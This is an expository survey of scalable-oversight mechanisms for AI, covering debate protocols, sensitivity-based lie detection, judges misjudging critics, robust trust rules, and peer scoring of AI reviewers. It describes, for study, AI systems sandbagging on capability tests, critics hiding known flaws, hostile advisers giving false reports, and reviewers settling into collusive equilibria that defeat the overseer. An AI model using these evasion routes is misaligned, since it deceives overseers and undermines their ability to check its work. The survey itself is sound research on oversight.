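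Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. B gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. A can only pick one at random, and it will probably pick a true one, for which B's probability is off by just 0.1. If A does the same at the next level, B is off by only 0.01. A therefore earns almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

The protocol needs arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Without this limit, B could defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on each of many subclaims. An honest prover with a stable argument that it fully understands can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels, whatever B does.

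The corresponding guarantee for B is weaker. For every strategy of A, there is some strategy for B that keeps A's average earnings to at most

P(A is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that B can reduce by using more computation. B's strategy may depend on A's. The proof constructs it by looking for ways in which A could tell B's estimates from the truth, and correcting the estimates until A has none left. This can only begin once A's strategy is fixed. (The construction also uses the true answers, so it shows that a good B of limited size exists and leaves it to training to find one.)

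The matching solution concept is *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader (here A) commits to a strategy and a follower (B) observes it before choosing a best reply. Under the stated assumptions about stability and ability, A answers nearly all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium.

The order of commitment matters because having a good reply to each of A's strategies does not guarantee that B has one strategy that is good against all of them. If B can check only one of the two steps in the earlier example, it can find the flaw when it knows which step A hid it in. Without knowing that, B can do no better than check a step at random and find the flaw half the time.

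The paper recommends updating the estimator, B, several times for each update of the prover, so that B stays close to a best reply. Training B this way builds in something like a belief about its opponent. If the overseer later pairs B with a different prover, the theorem implies that some estimator could handle that prover, but it doesn't guarantee that B will.

The reward margin for honesty can also be small. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right 80% of the time earns at most about 0.0031 plus η, so η must be below about 0.0008 to guarantee that the honest prover earns more. The theorem also covers only average accuracy over a distribution of questions, so it permits errors on particular ones.

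### Searching for a lie at random

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each question and a B that needs no knowledge of A's strategy. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a sensitivity limit ρ. A then states an answer to the main question. At each of d levels:

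1. A splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the agreed rule does not lead from these answers to A's claim, A loses.
2. B calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in A's answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, A loses.
3. B picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

At the bottom, the judge answers the remaining question. A wins if its answer matches the judge's and loses otherwise.

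The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*. Call a set S of subclaims *sensitive* if reversing A's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. The measure is the solution to a linear program, which assigns a weight w_S to every sensitive set:

maximise Σ w_S, subject to w_S ≥ 0 and Σ w_S ≤ 1 over the sets S that contain subclaim i, for every i.

The *dual* program has the same solution. It gives each subclaim a weight tᵢ:

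minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in S, for every sensitive set S.

B picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights.

For example, A might claim that most of the 99 published papers on some question support its view, and say that 66 of them do. The conclusion changes only if at least 17 of those 66 don't support it. B can therefore give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the others zero, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use round fractions: if two thirds of the papers support the view, at least a sixth of all papers must be misreported to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = (2/3)/(1/6) = 4. If A instead says that only 50 of the 99 support its view, a single error would change the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 50 and B objects.

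The proof that B catches lies is short. If A's claim is false, at least one of its answers to the subclaims must be false, because the agreed rule would otherwise have given the true conclusion. Correcting all the false answers reverses the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive set. The dual program gives every sensitive set a total weight of at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. B therefore lands on a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. That answer is the next claim, so the same argument applies at every level, and A loses with probability at least

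ρ^(−d).

With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run detects a lie with probability at least 1/64. After n independent runs, the probability that A's lie goes undetected is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 293. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every branch would require asking the judge 970,299 questions.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it can learn how the judge decides only by asking the judge questions. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point in an argument whose bottom-level questions are all different. A checker that asks m questions can then distinguish a true conclusion from some false alternative with an advantage of at most mρ^(−d). To be right 99% of the time in both cases, it needs at least 0.98ρ^d questions, or 63 in the example. This limit holds even if the checker sees the whole argument in advance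 and an honest B helps it.

### Is honesty dominant?

Li and colleagues say that following this protocol honestly is a dominant strategy for both debaters. For A, honesty is only weakly dominant. If A knows the right answer and has a suitable argument for it, honesty wins every run whatever B does. A lie can do equally well if A expects B to be careless, but it can never do better.

The description is only approximately accurate for B. The linear program in effect solves a hide-and-seek game, in which A chooses a sensitive set of subclaims to lie about and B chooses one subclaim to inspect. Its primal solution gives a way for A to spread its lies as thinly as possible, and its dual solution gives B's search strategy. B's random search is therefore a minimax strategy, and B can do better if it has information about where A is lying. If B knew which of A's answers were false, it could pick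 a false one at every level and win a single run for certain, while the prescribed search might win only one run in 64.

Repetition removes most of this advantage. After 293 runs, the prescribed search catches a lie with probability at least 99% against any A, so no other strategy can improve on it by more than one percentage point. But this near-dominance does not settle what a rational B will do if the runs reduce its payoff. If B is 90% sure where the lie is, and can avoid 0.15 of that reduction by looking only there, it has the same reason to take the shortcut as in the two-step game.

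Unlike in the two-step game, the overseer could run B's search itself, using a trusted program and a trusted source of randomness. The search requires knowing how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaims are true. This would work at least for rules like majority voting, where the weights are easy to find, though in general the number of sensitive sets can grow exponentially with q. With the search automated, A would be the only strategic player, so it would no longer matter what A believes about B's diligence or whether B secretly wants A's claim to pass.

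Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, replace the two debaters with a single AI system that proves to the judge that it carried out a long computation correctly. They argue that debate may be unrealistic in assuming that the two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. The computation must be *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human judgements it uses are changed. The judge can therefore check a sample of these judgements instead of all of them. In one version, the number the judge has to check is proportional to 1/ε.

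Li and colleagues point out that robustness in this sense implies that the fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. Each approach covers some cases that the other doesn't. Chen and colleagues' approach needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while in Li and colleagues' protocol, A can build its argument as it goes. Some of the single-prover protocols are also secure only against a prover with limited computing power, so they rely on an assumption about one system's absolute ability rather than the debaters' relative abilities.

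### Assumptions about ability and about the judge

The protocol of Li and colleagues makes no assumption about what the debaters believe about each other, but it does assume that A knows the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up and can find an argument that stays within the sensitivity limit. Many correct arguments exceed that limit. A proof with q steps that must all be correct has a sensitivity of q, so A could lose with a valid proof of a true theorem if q is above the limit. The protocol errs on the side of rejection here, which is safe only if rejecting a correct answer does little harm.

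The overseer chooses the limit, ρ. A higher limit allows more arguments but makes lies easier to hide. With three levels, raising ρ from 4 to 8 increases the runs needed for 99% confidence from 293 to 2,356.

Earlier protocols require other abilities of debaters. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater has to predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 whether approximate predictions would be enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how few questions a judge needs to ask and assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, or when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters cannot exploit.

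All of these protocols also rely on the judge's answers at the bottom level. An honest A never loses if the judge is always right, so the overseer can reject A's claim after a single loss. But if the judge makes random errors on 1% of questions, an honest A has only about a 5% chance of getting through 293 runs without a loss. The overseer would then have to judge A by its loss rate, which is about 1% if A is honest and at least 2.5% if A is lying, and would need roughly 1,500 runs to tell the two apart with 99% reliability.

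More runs do not help if the judge repeatedly makes the same mistake. A debater that knows of such a mistake can build a false argument that depends on it, and the judge will confirm the false answer every time the search reaches it. The random search can find A's lie without the overseer knowing where it is, but this protects the overseer only if the judge recognises the lie. That is harder for a judge that misreads what the debaters know.

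## What if the judge misjudges how capable the debaters are?

Debate protocols use the judge only to answer simple questions at the end of an argument. A real judge, human or AI, also draws conclusions from what the debaters do. If a debater known for finding flaws raises no objection, the judge will probably become more confident in the claim. How much more confident depends on how capable the judge believes the debater is, and the protocols' guarantees don't cover mistakes in this belief.

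### What silence tells the judge

Suppose that half of all claims are flawed. A critic finds an existing flaw with probability q, reports every flaw it finds and never invents one. It stays silent on all the sound claims, which make up 1/2 of the total, and on the flawed claims where it misses the flaw, which make up (1 − q)/2. After silence, the claim is therefore sound with probability

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − q)/2) = 1/(2 − q).

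A judge who assumes that q is 0.9 is 91% confident in a claim that goes unchallenged. If q is really 0.3, the judge should be only 59% confident, which is not much higher than the 50% the judge started with.

If the judge gains 1 by accepting a sound claim and loses 4 by accepting a flawed one, it should accept only when at least 80% confident that the claim is sound. This judge accepts after silence and expects to gain 0.55 per claim, but loses 1.06 on average. A judge who knew only that q was at least 0.3 could rely on no more than a 59% chance that the claim was sound, and would reject it.

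The loss grows if those making the claims notice the judge's mistake. Once they learn that the critic misses most flaws, they may take less care or hide more flaws on purpose. If 80% of claims are flawed and q is 0.3, a claim that the critic doesn't challenge is sound only 26% of the time.

Adding critics helps if they miss different flaws. With n critics who miss flaws independently, the formula becomes 1/(1 + (1 − q)ⁿ), so silence from seven critics with q = 0.3 raises the judge's confidence to 92%. But seven copies of one model may all miss the same flaws. Their silence is then no stronger evidence than the silence of one, and the judge's confidence should still be 59%.

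An overseer can estimate q by planting known flaws. A critic that finds 90 out of 100 planted flaws probably has a q between 0.83 and 0.94 for flaws of that kind, which puts the judge's confidence between 85% and 94%. The larger worry is that planted flaws may differ from real ones. An AI system trying to get a bad claim accepted will choose flaws it expects the critic to miss, and q may be far lower for those.

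A critic can also stay silent about a flaw it has found. A critic that finds 90% of flaws but reports only a third of those it finds looks to the judge exactly like an honest critic with q = 0.3. Beliefs about ability and honesty can also interact. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user decides whether to delegate a task to an AI agent after the agent reports its confidence, and the agent may be honest or strategic. Delegating after a low report makes sense only if the user thinks the agent is highly able and has real doubt about its honesty, because a low report from an agent known to be honest would just mean that the task was hard.

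People seem to find it hard to separate ability from honesty. In a laboratory experiment that Meloso reports, human evaluators had difficulty learning the strategies of the people who sent them reports, and they overreacted to whether a report proved accurate. A model in which evaluators mistake accuracy for truthfulness fitted their behaviour well. The mistake did some good in the experiment, because it gave reporters less reason to misreport. In oversight it could do harm, because a very able critic would earn the judge's trust with accurate reports and could then exploit that trust by staying silent about something important.

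### When the debaters misjudge the judge

Debaters also have to guess what the judge can follow. Suppose critic B has found a crash caused by three parts of a program interacting. B can explain the interaction, or it can make the simpler argument that similar programs have failed before, which it could make even if this program had no flaw. The judge would follow the technical explanation 90% of the time, but B thinks the figure is 40%. B expects the simpler argument to succeed half the time, so it makes that argument instead.

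The judge assumes that B knows how capable the judge is. It therefore concludes that B would have explained a specific crash if it had found one, and accepts the program. B had found the flaw but did not explain it, so the verdict is wrong even though the judge would probably have understood the explanation.

So the judge needs to know the probability that B both finds a flaw and chooses to explain it. If B finds 90% of flaws but explains only two thirds of those, this probability is 60%. If B then raises no technical objection to a claim, the claim is sound with probability 71%, even though the judge was right about B's skill.

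B can also overestimate the judge and give an explanation that the judge can't tell from a bluff. This may help explain why debate has brought smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic than on questions about a hidden text, where the judge lacks only information and can check a quotation. A judge who lacks skill may be unable to check even a complete proof.

If B is allowed to make both arguments, the judge no longer has to guess. Economists call the corresponding assumption *normality*. *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) describes it informally as having no cost or time limit on presenting evidence, and credits one version, the "full reports condition", to Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi. This is a strong assumption when a human judge has only an hour to hear a debater discuss ten thousand lines of code.

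### Sceptical judges and opposed debaters

A judge can sometimes manage without good beliefs about the debaters. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) studies when competition between parties with a stake in a decision brings out all the relevant information. The parties can give the decision maker verifiable information.

Suppose a developer has run ten safety tests on a program and can prove any pass, but would rather not mention the failures. A sceptical judge counts every test that the developer doesn't show as a failure, so the developer shows all the passes and the judge learns the full result. This works without a second party, but the judge has to know that there were ten tests and which result the developer wants. A judge who doesn't know about the tenth test won't notice that it is missing. Milgrom and Roberts similarly found that competition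 may be unnecessary when the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed.

If the judge is naive or poorly informed, competition between the parties is not enough in general, but it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a rival who wants the program rejected will bring up the failed tenth test, so the judge doesn't have to know about it in advance.

Both methods can go wrong when a debater is less capable than the judge assumes. If the developer could run only six of the ten tests, the sceptical judge treats the other four as failures and may reject a good program. If the rival never found out about the failed test, the naive judge accepts a bad program.

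Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, asked how little the speakers need to be able to prove. In their games, several informed speakers send messages in turn, and the decision maker may know very little about their preferences or strategies. They found the conditions under which a *robust inference rule* exists, one that still leads the decision maker to full and correct conclusions. If the decision maker knows only that the speakers have conflicting preferences, the conditions are surprisingly weak, because someone will always want to correct a mistaken inference.

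In a small example, debater A either says that a program is sound or names an input that crashes it. The judge accepts A's statement unless debater B disproves it, in which case the judge gives the opposite verdict. B can disprove a false claim that the program is sound by showing a crash, and a false report of a crash by running the program on that input, but nobody can disprove a true statement.

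The judge knows that the debaters want different verdicts, but not which debater wants which. If A wants the right verdict, A makes a true statement, which B cannot disprove. If A wants the wrong verdict, B wants the right one and will disprove any statement that would lead to the wrong one. The verdict is right in both cases, and neither debater has to predict the other. The form of the statements matters, because if A could say only "the program is faulty", B would have to prove the whole program sound to disprove it.

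In *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, a related working paper, Lipman and Seppi consider parties whose payoffs depend on the decision but not directly on what they know, as in trials, lobbying and political debates. Debaters who only want to win have payoffs of this kind.

The rule is robust to the debaters' preferences and strategies, but it does require that the debater who wants the right outcome has found the flaw. If A wants a faulty program to pass and B finds crashes with probability 0.3, the program passes 70% of the time. If A instead wants the program rejected but can't find a crash, nothing A can truthfully say will get it rejected.

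### When some of the evidence may be missing

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, built a model that can allow for this kind of ignorance. Suppose an overseer must choose one of several patches for a program, each written by a different AI system that wants its own patch chosen. Each system knows how good its patch is but may not be able to prove it.

They assume that

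- the systems' private information is statistically independent,
- each system can present all the evidence it has (normality), and
- all the possible types of a system are indifferent between the same outcomes, and differ at most in which direction they prefer.

The last condition always holds when there are only two verdicts. Under these assumptions, and a matching one about the overseer's payoff, the overseer has an optimal rule that is *robustly incentive compatible*: each system does best by telling the truth and showing all its evidence, even if it knows the others' types, reports and evidence, whatever those are. This property is stronger than both ex post incentive compatibility and dominance.

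The overseer loses nothing by requiring robustness in this case. A system might be hiding proof that its patch is poor, but the overseer could get that proof only by choosing the patch more often as a reward. That would defeat the purpose of getting the proof, which is to choose the patch less often.

The overseer still has to decide what a missing proof means. Ben-Porath and colleagues work this out for evidence that is either perfect or absent. Let v\* be the value the overseer gives to a patch without proof. A system shows its proof only if the patch is better than v\*, so v\* has to equal the average quality of patches that have no proof or are worse than v\*. If quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a system has proof with probability q whatever the quality, the solution is

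v\* = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

This is about 0.24 for q = 0.9 and 0.46 for q = 0.3. Here the silent party has something to gain from speaking, so its silence is evidence against it, and that evidence is stronger the more able the party is.

An overseer that assumes q = 0.9 when it is really 0.3 values unproven patches at 0.24, though they average 0.46. It will then pick a patch with a proven quality of 0.3 over an unproven one that is probably better. The rule is still robust to the systems' beliefs, because no system has a reason to hide a good proof whatever it believes about the others, but it is not robust to errors in the overseer's own beliefs.

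The assumption that agents have independent information is harder to justify in a debate. Two critics of different patches might have unrelated information, but two debaters have read the same program, so if one has found a crash, the other is more likely to know of it too.

### Rewarding the side with more arguments

A judge who can't weigh arguments may still be able to tell which side has more of them. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. One economist could cite 32 historical cases and the other 8, but the politician doesn't know which has more and has time to check only four from each, a number both can easily supply.

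The politician can publish a random ranking of every set of four cases that either economist might submit, and declare that the higher-ranked submission wins. The economist with the stronger side can choose four cases from 32 in 35,960 ways, while the other can choose four from 8 in only 70. The weaker side therefore holds the highest-ranked set with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. Each economist does best to submit its own highest-ranked set whatever it believes about the other, so the politician doesn't have to assume anything about what they know of each other.

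If each economist does know which cases the other can cite, a different rule does better. The politician highlights a small random selection of sets and picks a random winner for each pair of highlighted sets. The economist with many sets very probably has a highlighted one that beats everything the rival could submit, and the error falls below 0.004%, but this economist has to know the rival's options to choose that set. Heckett and Conitzer show that without such knowledge, in some situations no rule can have an error below n/(2m), where m and n are the numbers of possible submissions on the right and wrong sides.

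They also found that making the right side more capable can increase the judge's error. In one of their games, each debater holds a single argument, and the arguments beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. The right side always holds the argument that beats its opponent's, so the judge never errs. If the right side gains access to all three arguments, it can no longer work out which one its opponent has, and every possible rule then has an error of at least 1/6.

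The ranking rule depends heavily on how many arguments a debater can find. If the economist with 32 cases finds only 16, the error rises to 3.7%, and if the economist finds only 8, it rises to 50%. The rule is also wrong for questions that one argument should settle. For example, a critic with one input that crashes the program would lose 99.9% of the time to a developer with 999 successful test runs.

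### When the adviser may be hostile

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider a decision maker with one adviser. With probability α the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports how likely a statement is to be true. Otherwise it may report anything, and the decision maker plans for the worst case. They prove that the best rule always has a *trust region*. The decision maker accepts a report inside the region as stated, and treats a report outside it as if it were at the edge.

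For a true-or-false question, the region is an interval around the decision maker's prior belief. If α is at most 1/2, the interval shrinks to the prior and the decision maker ignores the adviser. Above 1/2, it widens as α rises. As an example, suppose that an aligned adviser is equally likely to report any probability between 0 and 1, and that the decision maker's loss is the square of its error. Dworczak and Smolin's conditions then put the lower end of the interval at

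[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α),

and the upper end at the same distance below 1. With α = 0.9, the decision maker trusts reports between 24% and 76%, so it treats a report of 99% as 76%. Even with α = 0.99, it trusts nothing above 92%.

A less reliable adviser can be useful when a question has more possible answers. Suppose one of ten modules is faulty, each is equally likely to be, and an aligned adviser knows which. If the adviser is aligned with probability α = 0.2, the module it names is faulty with probability at least 0.2, twice the prior, even if a hostile adviser never names the right one. On a yes-or-no question, a hostile adviser could give the wrong answer just often enough to make every report worthless. An overseer with little trust in a critic might therefore do better to ask where the fault is than whether there is one, if it already knows there is a fault.

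The decision maker doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. When the adviser and the decision maker each have finitely many possible pieces of information, an optimal rule is also a best reply to some hostile reporting strategy, a property that Dworczak and Smolin call *robust rationalizability*. But the decision maker has to know α and how informative an aligned adviser's reports are. A well-meaning but overconfident adviser doesn't count as aligned. The decision maker could group it with the advisers who might say anything, which lowers α. If α falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the interval narrows to between 36% and 64%.

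Known totals don't fully protect against false reports either. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which the designer knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. The designer gains 1 for each treated patient who is helped and loses 1 for each who is harmed. An AI system examines an attribute shared by exactly the 40% of patients whom the treatment would help. A hostile system can report that the treatment helps none of these patients and two thirds of the others. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known total. The designer then treats the 60% whom the treatment harms, and averages −0.6 across all patients instead of the 0.4 that a true report would have given.

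A revised version, Fudenberg and Liang (2026), lets the designer fix the share of patients to treat and limit how informative the system's inputs are. Suppose the treatment would help 4/9 of patients, and the designer weights the worst case by 5/8 and the best case by 3/8. With no such limit on the inputs, a system that treats 4/9 of patients has a best case of 4/9 and a worst case of −4/9. The weighted average is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody. If the system instead treats only 1/6 of patients, and its inputs can never identify a group in which the treatment helps fewer than a third, the best case is 1/6 and the worst is −1/18, for a weighted average of 1/36.

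Fudenberg and Liang assume that the system knows exactly how its inputs relate to the outcome, so they do not consider how capable it is. Their worst case still covers incompetence, because it includes every way of choosing patients. A well-meaning system that learned nothing from its inputs would in effect choose at random and average −1/54, a smaller loss than the worst case. But an incompetent system can do worse than the best case, so a designer who relies on the best case and overrates the system may delegate when treating nobody would be better.

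## Can an overseer use AI systems' knowledge of one another to keep them honest?

An overseer who knows little about two AI systems may still be able to use what the systems know about each other. Systems that trained on similar data or examined the same program may have a good idea of each other's abilities, aims and findings. The overseer could compare their reports and reward the systems according to how well the reports fit together. In a framework published in September 2026, Bergemann and colleagues work out how much an overseer could achieve this way. Their examples are simple enough for a reader to check what happens when the systems predict each other wrongly.

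### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

An AI agent's type in this framework includes the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs, and how much it can learn about the state of the world. The overseer knows none of these. The agent first sends a report, which may be a statement or its score on a test before deployment. The overseer replies with a recommended action and a schedule of rewards, and the agent then acts. The rewards have to make honesty and obedience worthwhile together, because an agent might pretend to be weak to get loose supervision and then do something dangerous.

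The overseer's one advantage is that agents can understate their ability on a test but cannot overstate it. A capable agent can fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but a weak agent cannot pass a test that is beyond it.

Whether this is enough depends on how ability and bias are related. Suppose the right action is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent with bias b prefers an action higher by b, and the overseer can only set a cap on actions. The ideal cap is 1 − b, or the agent's highest feasible action if that is lower. A weak agent that cannot go above 0.7 and has a bias of 0.1 then has an ideal cap of 0.7, while a strong agent that can reach 1 and has a bias of 0.4 has an ideal cap of 0.6. The strong agent would deliberately fail the test to get the looser cap. If the biases are swapped, the ideal caps are 0.6 for the weak agent and 0.9 for the strong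 one, so the strong agent has no reason to fail the test and the weak agent cannot pass it.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing lets the overseer do as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias when bias falls as ability rises. When bias rises with ability, testing is no better than setting a single cap for every agent. An overseer worried that the most capable systems are the least aligned therefore needs another source of information, such as a second AI system.

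### Scoring each report against the other

With several agents, each agent's type also includes a hierarchy of beliefs about the others. Bergemann and colleagues construct a *universal type space* that contains every coherent hierarchy. The agents need not share a prior with each other or with the overseer, but the overseer can use peer scoring only if it knows what each possible type believes about the other agents' types.

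Their example is like a code review. A program is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and two AI reviewers examine it. If it is sound, both reviewers get a clean result and are type H. If it is faulty, one finds the fault and is type L, while the other gets a clean result and is type H. Each reviewer is equally likely to be the one who finds it. The human gets 1 if both reviewers approve a sound program or both reject a faulty one, and 0 otherwise. But each reviewer gets 1 from approving, whether the program is sound or faulty.

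A type H reviewer thinks the other is type H with probability 2/3, and a type L reviewer is certain of it. The overseer can use this difference. Let βₜ(s) be the probability that type t gives to the other reviewer being type s. A reviewer who reports t when the other reports s receives the score

2βₜ(s) − βₜ(H)² − βₜ(L)².

This is a *quadratic scoring rule*, a standard formula under which people who predict something do best, on average, by stating their true probabilities. It gives these scores:

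| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reviewer reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a type H reviewer expects 5/9 from reporting H and 1/3 from reporting L. A type L reviewer expects 1 from reporting L and 7/9 from reporting H. Both types therefore expect 2/9 more from reporting honestly than from lying.

The overseer tells both reviewers to approve if both report H, and to reject otherwise. It pays each reviewer the score times a positive number Λ, deducts whatever the reviewer gains from approving, and imposes an unlimited penalty if either disobeys. In the honest equilibrium, the human gets the full payoff of 1.

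The general result is much stronger. If no two types of an agent have the same beliefs about the others, the overseer can implement any rule that the agents are able to carry out, however much they dislike it. A false report lowers an agent's reward on average by Λ times the squared distance between its true beliefs and the beliefs of the type it claims to be (in the example, the squared distance is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9). With a large enough Λ, this loss outweighs anything the agent could gain by lying. The result assumes that the overseer can give unlimited rewards at no loss to itself, which Bergemann and colleagues think is more reasonable for AI systems than for people.

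### When the reviewers mispredict each other

Type H and type L reviewers want the same thing, so the overseer can tell them apart only by their beliefs. Two calculations that are not in the paper show how fragile that distinction is.

Suppose first that a type H reviewer expects the other to report H with probability p. It expects (1 + 6p)/9 from reporting H and 2p − 1 from reporting L, both multiplied by Λ. Lying pays more if

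2p − 1 > (1 + 6p)/9, which means p > 5/6.

Larger rewards do not help, because Λ multiplies both sides, and when p is above 5/6 they only make lying more attractive. p can exceed 5/6 even if the reviewer is right about the program. The reviewer may correctly believe that the other reviewer is type H with probability 2/3, but suspect that a type L reviewer would report H more than half the time.

For either type, reporting H is a best reply when p is below 5/6, and reporting L is when p is above 5/6. The deletion procedure for rationalizable strategies therefore deletes nothing, so every combination of reports remains possible.

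The scheme also has bad equilibria in which the reviewers predict each other perfectly. Suppose one reviewer always reports H and the other always reports L, whatever they find. The first earns 1/9 and would earn −1 by switching to L, while the second earns 1 and would earn 7/9 by switching to H. Neither gains by switching, but the overseer rejects every program and the human's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. The reviewer that always reports L has no incentive to return to the honest equilibrium, because it now earns Λ each time instead of an average of 2Λ/3.

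In another equilibrium, both reviewers ignore their findings and each reports H with probability 5/6. Each then earns 2Λ/3 on average, the same as they would from reporting honestly, and the human again gets 1/2.

These equilibria do not contradict the theorem, which concerns partial implementation. Full implementation, which Bergemann and colleagues leave to future work, could also deter collusion between agents. For now, peer scoring has the same weakness as paying two reviewers to agree, although it makes much better use of what the agents know.

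### An old result that its discoverers doubted

The peer-scoring result is similar in spirit to a famous theorem about auctions. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows when a seller can use bidders' information about each other, which the seller lacks, to earn as much as if it knew what every bidder was willing to pay.

*Quasi-Robust Multiagent Contracts* (Arya, Demski and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example. Suppose an object is worth either 1 or 2 to each of two bidders, and their values match with probability p, which is above 1/2. If the higher bidder wins and pays its bid, a bidder with value 2 would gain by claiming a value of 1. The seller can prevent this by attaching a side bet to every low bid. A low bidder pays an extra kp if the other bids high and receives k(1 − p) if the other bids low, where k sets the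 size of the bet. A bidder with value 1 breaks even on the bet on average, but a bidder with value 2 who bids 1 expects to lose k(2p − 1), because the other bidder probably has value 2 as well.

With p = 0.75, the side payments are only about 0.19 and 0.06. With p = 0.51, the low bidder must be ready to pay or receive more than 6 for an object worth at most 2. The payments grow without limit as p approaches 1/2.

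Cremer and McLean saw that their theorem implied that private information should almost never matter in practice. In a passage that Arya and colleagues quote, they wrote that intuition and informal evidence "suggest this result is counterfactual". Economists have since found several reasons why it might fail:

- Bidders may be averse to risk or unable to pay large sums. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Robert with showing that either one is enough to defeat the result. Bergemann and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that rewards are unlimited and that agents care only about the average.
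- Two types may have the same beliefs about the others but different preferences. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, made this the central objection. A reviewer with a private stake in approval and one without might expect exactly the same of their partner, and no score based on the partner's report could then distinguish them.
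- The seller may not know the bidders' beliefs precisely. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, found that full extraction survives a little uncertainty about beliefs but not a lot.
- There may be other equilibria. *Unique Implementation of the Full Surplus Extraction Outcome in Auctions* gives an example where no mechanism makes full extraction the only Bayesian equilibrium outcome, though auctions that proceed in stages solve the problem in the standard model.

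Researchers disagree about how common the exceptions in the second group are. According to Lopomo and colleagues, Heifetz and Neeman found that beliefs do not typically reveal preferences, while later researchers reached the opposite conclusion using a different mathematical definition of "typically".

Arya and colleagues also studied a seller that must design the auction before learning p, assuming that p is equally likely to lie anywhere in some interval. If the interval is centred on 0.7 and extends more than 0.1 in each direction, the best auction makes honesty a dominant strategy. If it extends more than 0.2 in each direction, so that it reaches below 1/2, the best auction ignores the correlation between the bidders.

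Cremer and McLean had already shown that full extraction is sometimes possible with dominant strategies. The seller can run an auction in which honest bidding is a dominant strategy and charge each bidder an entry fee that depends only on the others' bids. Beliefs then affect whether a bidder agrees to take part, but not what it bids. This doesn't help much in the code review, because the reviewers want the same thing whatever they find.

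### Peer prediction with language models

Economists and computer scientists have developed related schemes under the name *peer prediction*, mainly for surveys and crowdsourced work. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted one to language models. Their overseer doesn't have to know what each type believes. Instead, a separate model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after it sees another participant's answer. The score of the participant whose answer the expert sees, the "source", is

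log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

averaged over targets and experts. A source earns more if its answer helps the expert predict what others say. The expert can be much weaker than the participants.

For example, suppose the expert initially puts the probability that the target will call a program faulty at 0.5, and raises it to 0.8 if the source calls the program faulty or lowers it to 0.2 if the source calls the program sound. A source that has found a fault, and agrees with the expert's estimates, expects a score of about 0.19 if it reports the fault and −0.64 if it denies it. But this assumes the target is honest. If the target always says the opposite of what it believes, the source does best to do the same, and again expects about 0.19.

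Qiu and colleagues' first theorem shows that when everyone shares a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher payoff. Other equilibria can still give the same payoffs, as this reversal of all the answers does.

Their second theorem drops the shared prior. Participants and experts draw their priors independently from one population, and honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of both. With n participants and m experts, a sufficient condition is

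m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

I₀ limits how strongly one answer can be evidence for another, L₀ limits how much priors differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε by deviating from honesty. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts for a question with four possible answers. For free text of up to a thousand characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

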